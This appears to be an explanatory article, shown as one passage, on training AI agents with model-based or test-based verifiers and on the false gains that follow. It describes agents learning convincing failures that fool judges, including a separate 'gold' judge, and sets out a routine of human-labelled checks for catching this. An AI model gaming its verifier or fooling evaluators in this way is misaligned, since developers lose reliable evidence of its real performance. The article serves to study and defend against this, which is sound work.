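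The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the figures come from the company that makes the product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a command planted to be clearly dangerous is probably easier for a model to recognise than a real overreach.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.

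## Using the same verifier to train an agent and to measure it

A developer who has trained an agent on a verifier's verdicts can't use the same verifier to find out whether the agent improved. Training makes the agent more likely to do whatever the verifier accepts, including failures that look like successes. The agent's score from the verifier can therefore rise even if the agent completes no more tasks than before.

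Suppose an agent succeeds on 47% of its tasks and the developer trains it with the stricter verifier (TPR 0.84, FPR 0.29). Training leaves the true success rate at 47%, but the agent's mistakes become more convincing, and the verifier now accepts 50% of them. The reported score, which is the share of attempts accepted, changes as follows:

- Before training: 0.84 × 0.47 + 0.29 × 0.53 = 55%
- After training: 0.84 × 0.47 + 0.50 × 0.53 = 66%

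The score has risen by 11 points with no real gain. Correcting both scores with the error rates from before training gives 47% and 67%, which increases the false gain to 20 points.

If the verifier's error rates had stayed the same, a score of 66% would have meant a real gain of 20 points. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of the two cases occurred. The score can also stay steady while the agent gets worse. At the new false positive rate, an agent that succeeded on only 14% of tasks would still score 55%.

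Developers often give one judge several of these jobs. In *Weblica* (2026), a GPT-4o judge selected 51,700 demonstrations and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time, though that rate may not hold for later versions of the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes such evaluators as suitable for both benchmarking and learning, but warns that treating their verdicts as the truth can bias training.

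In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to choose demonstrations and to reward a web agent. They then trained a cheaper judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts and tested it on 500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had also labelled. It matched 89.8% of the labels. But if GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted a failed attempt, the test counted the cheaper judge as correct for accepting it too.

### An experiment with leaky unit tests

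Zhang (2026) measured how far training rewards can differ from real ability in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study was preregistered, so its main analysis was fixed before the results were known.

Zhang trained copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 Python problems. One group earned a reward for passing each problem's original tests (about three per problem), and the other for passing a newer set of about 105 per problem. Each group had five training runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other problems, using the larger test sets.

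The group with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the other problems, it finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Both groups improved by about 2 to 3 points on new problems of the same type.

Only part of the extra reward went to wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones and found real bugs in about 48% of them. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty new tests or time limits.

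Several findings help to explain why the wrong rewards did so little harm:

- The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 recurring errors that Zhang checked, their wrongly accepted programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as those of the trained models.
- Right and wrong programs earned the same reward if they passed, so training usually had no reason to prefer the wrong ones. In only about 12% of the groups with a passing program were all the passing programs wrong.
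- Wrongly accepted programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model wasn't learning to exploit the tests.

The weak tests therefore inflated the reward from the start but added little to its rise during training. In the worked example, by contrast, the false positive rate grows, which creates an apparent gain.

Zhang found similar patterns in two other small models, but larger models or longer training could give different results. On new problems whose original tests were weak, the first group finished 1.6 points behind, which hints at harm. That result depends heavily on a few problems and did not clearly recur in the other models.

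The lack of harm in this study may not carry over to model-based verifiers, because the verifier here was a set of tests. An agent that exploits a gap in one problem's tests gains only on that problem. But a model-based verifier relies on screenshots and statements that the agent can influence, so one habit, such as claiming to have compared prices, could earn the agent rewards on thousands of shopping tasks.

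Zhang's method of finding weak tests should carry over more easily. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. Problems with more wrongly accepted programs tended to give more undeserved reward later (rank correlation 0.80). An agent developer could have people label a few accepted attempts per task before training, then improve the verifier on the tasks where it makes the most mistakes.

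### Agents measured by an independent check

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows an extreme case in robotics. A vision-language model judged a robot agent during training and gave it higher and higher rewards, although the agent never completed the task. A developer who saw only those rewards would have reported steady progress.

*RoboReward* (2026) trained a real robot arm with rewards from a person or from one of two models, then compared the success rates. Rewards from a specialised model led to success rates much closer to those achieved with human rewards than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. This is a good way to compare sources of reward because it measures what the robot can do after training. But each success rate is based on 20 trials, so the margin of error can exceed 20 percentage points.

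*Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) offers a less direct comparison for web agents. It tested agents on offline copies of the WebVoyager sites and checked the pages they visited, the task's requirements and the site's database. These checks catch attempts that look successful on screen but leave the cart empty or the booking unsubmitted. The table lists its results beside the scores Yang and colleagues give for the live benchmark, where a model judges the attempts.

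| Agent | Live sites, model judge | Offline copies, database checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (general model) | 61.3% | 53.7% |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 47.1% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 46.8% |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 40.4% |

The three agents trained specifically for web tasks beat the general model on the live sites but did worse than it on the offline copies. Training that taught them to satisfy model judges would produce this pattern. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues gave Fara-7B only 37.9% on the live benchmark, which is further evidence that its scores were inflated.

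However, the tests also differ in their websites, task sets and software, and agents trained on live sites may do badly on copies of them. Web training doesn't always lead to a low score on the copies. Fara1.5-4B, a later agent whose developers added artificial environments to its training, scored 68.0% on them.

A better study would have both the training verifier and human judges score the same agent before and after training. No one seems to have published one for web or desktop agents.

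### Why a second verifier may not be enough

A developer can reserve a second verifier for measurement. This works if the two verifiers make different mistakes. For example, when Yang and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-VL-8B as the training judge, rewards rose higher than with GPT-4.1, but the agent did much worse on Online-Mind2Web, which has its own judge.

Measuring an agent with a separate verifier can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which language models trained with reasoning judges learned to fool a separate "gold" judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

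The earlier finding that nine frontier judges were worth about two votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges, from seven model families, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

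The number of effective votes comes from three steps:

1. For each judge, record a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right.
2. For each of the 36 pairs of judges, calculate the correlation between their errors: φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)). Here e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates, and b is the share of items that both got wrong.
3. Average the 36 correlations and use the result as ρ in the earlier formula for correlated votes.

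The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. If two judges are each wrong on 32% of items, then at this correlation, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not produce more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. These figures come from short texts, some of them ambiguous, so they may not apply to agents' attempts.

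The earlier voting experiment showed that asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Surfer 2* (2025) still takes the majority of three GPT-4o verdicts, partly to reduce the bias of a single judge.

If two verifiers share mistakes, the false gain in the worked example can appear on both. Suppose training replaces 21 of every 100 failures with a more convincing kind. If the second verifier accepts 60% of the new failures and accepted 20% of those they replaced, its score rises by about 4 points. A developer could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. A divergence between the two scores is a useful warning, but a rise in both is much weaker evidence that the agent has improved.

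Giving the second verifier different evidence probably helps more than choosing one from a different company. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) found that judges became too lenient when they were shown the agent's list of actions. If the list included typing "New York" into a field, the judge often counted the text as entered. Two verifiers that read this list could both make that mistake, while one that reads only the resulting page, or queries the database, would be less likely to make it.

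### Rechecking the verifier after each round

A developer can check for a false gain with this routine:

1. Before training, set aside some tasks, a set of labelled attempts and a second verifier. Don't use them to select demonstrations, give rewards or adjust prompts.
2. After each round of training, run the new agent on the reserved tasks and have both verifiers judge its attempts.
3. Have people label a random sample of the attempts the training verifier accepted, and another of those it rejected, without seeing the verdicts.
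4. Recalculate the training verifier's TPR and TNR from these labels.
5. Stop training if the accepted share keeps rising but the success rate in the human labels does not.

Let a be the share of accepted attempts that people judge successful, and m the same share among rejected attempts. Then

s = p × a + (1 − p) × m

TPR = p × a / s

TNR = (1 − p) × (1 − m) / (1 − s).

In the worked example, p is 0.66, a is 0.60 and m is 0.22 after training. The formulas give a success rate of 47%, a TPR of 0.84 and a TNR of 0.50, so the developer can see that the verifier has changed only in how it judges failures.

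The accepted attempts alone would raise suspicion. If the 11-point rise were due entirely to real improvement, precision would have increased from 72% to 86%, but it fell to 60%. About 50 labelled attempts are usually enough to tell 86% from 60%, although estimating TPR and TNR precisely takes many more.

People must check accepted attempts as well as rejected ones. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticises an evaluation because its reviewers skipped attempts already marked "success", so their corrections could only raise the score. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts marked as failures and attributed 9% of them to problems with the task or the judge, but their review also could not find failed attempts that the judge had wrongly accepted.

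*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, is a good model for this kind of check. Engineers labelled 300 randomly chosen test runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. The paper reports the judge's average score minus the engineers' average, which shows whether the judge's scores are too high or too low. The difference was close to zero for tests of single functions, but the judge's average was 5 points too high for tests of how functions work together.

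Each check misses some problems:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second verifier | Failures that fool only the training verifier | Failures that fool both verifiers |
| Old labelled attempts, judged again | Changes in the verifier, such as after a model update | New kinds of mistakes by the agent |
| Labels on accepted attempts | A fall in precision, and the habits behind it | Successes that the verifier rejects |
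| Labels on accepted and rejected attempts | Changes in TPR, TNR and true success | Failures that also fool people |

An agent that learns to produce failed attempts that look successful may fool human annotators as well as the verifier. Some of the reserved tasks should therefore have a script or database check that doesn't depend on how the attempt looks.

Slow changes are also easy to miss. If the false positive rate rises by 3 points per round, the agent's score goes up by only about 1.6 points each time, but after seven rounds the rate will have risen from 0.29 to 0.50. The developer should compare each new agent with the original as well as the previous one.

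Choosing the highest-scoring version creates another bias. If ten versions are equally good and each is scored on its own sample of 300 tasks, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing a version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

Human labels remain necessary throughout. Kohli cites a proof that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of reliable labels needed. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers publish the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and separately name the judge that produced the final scores.
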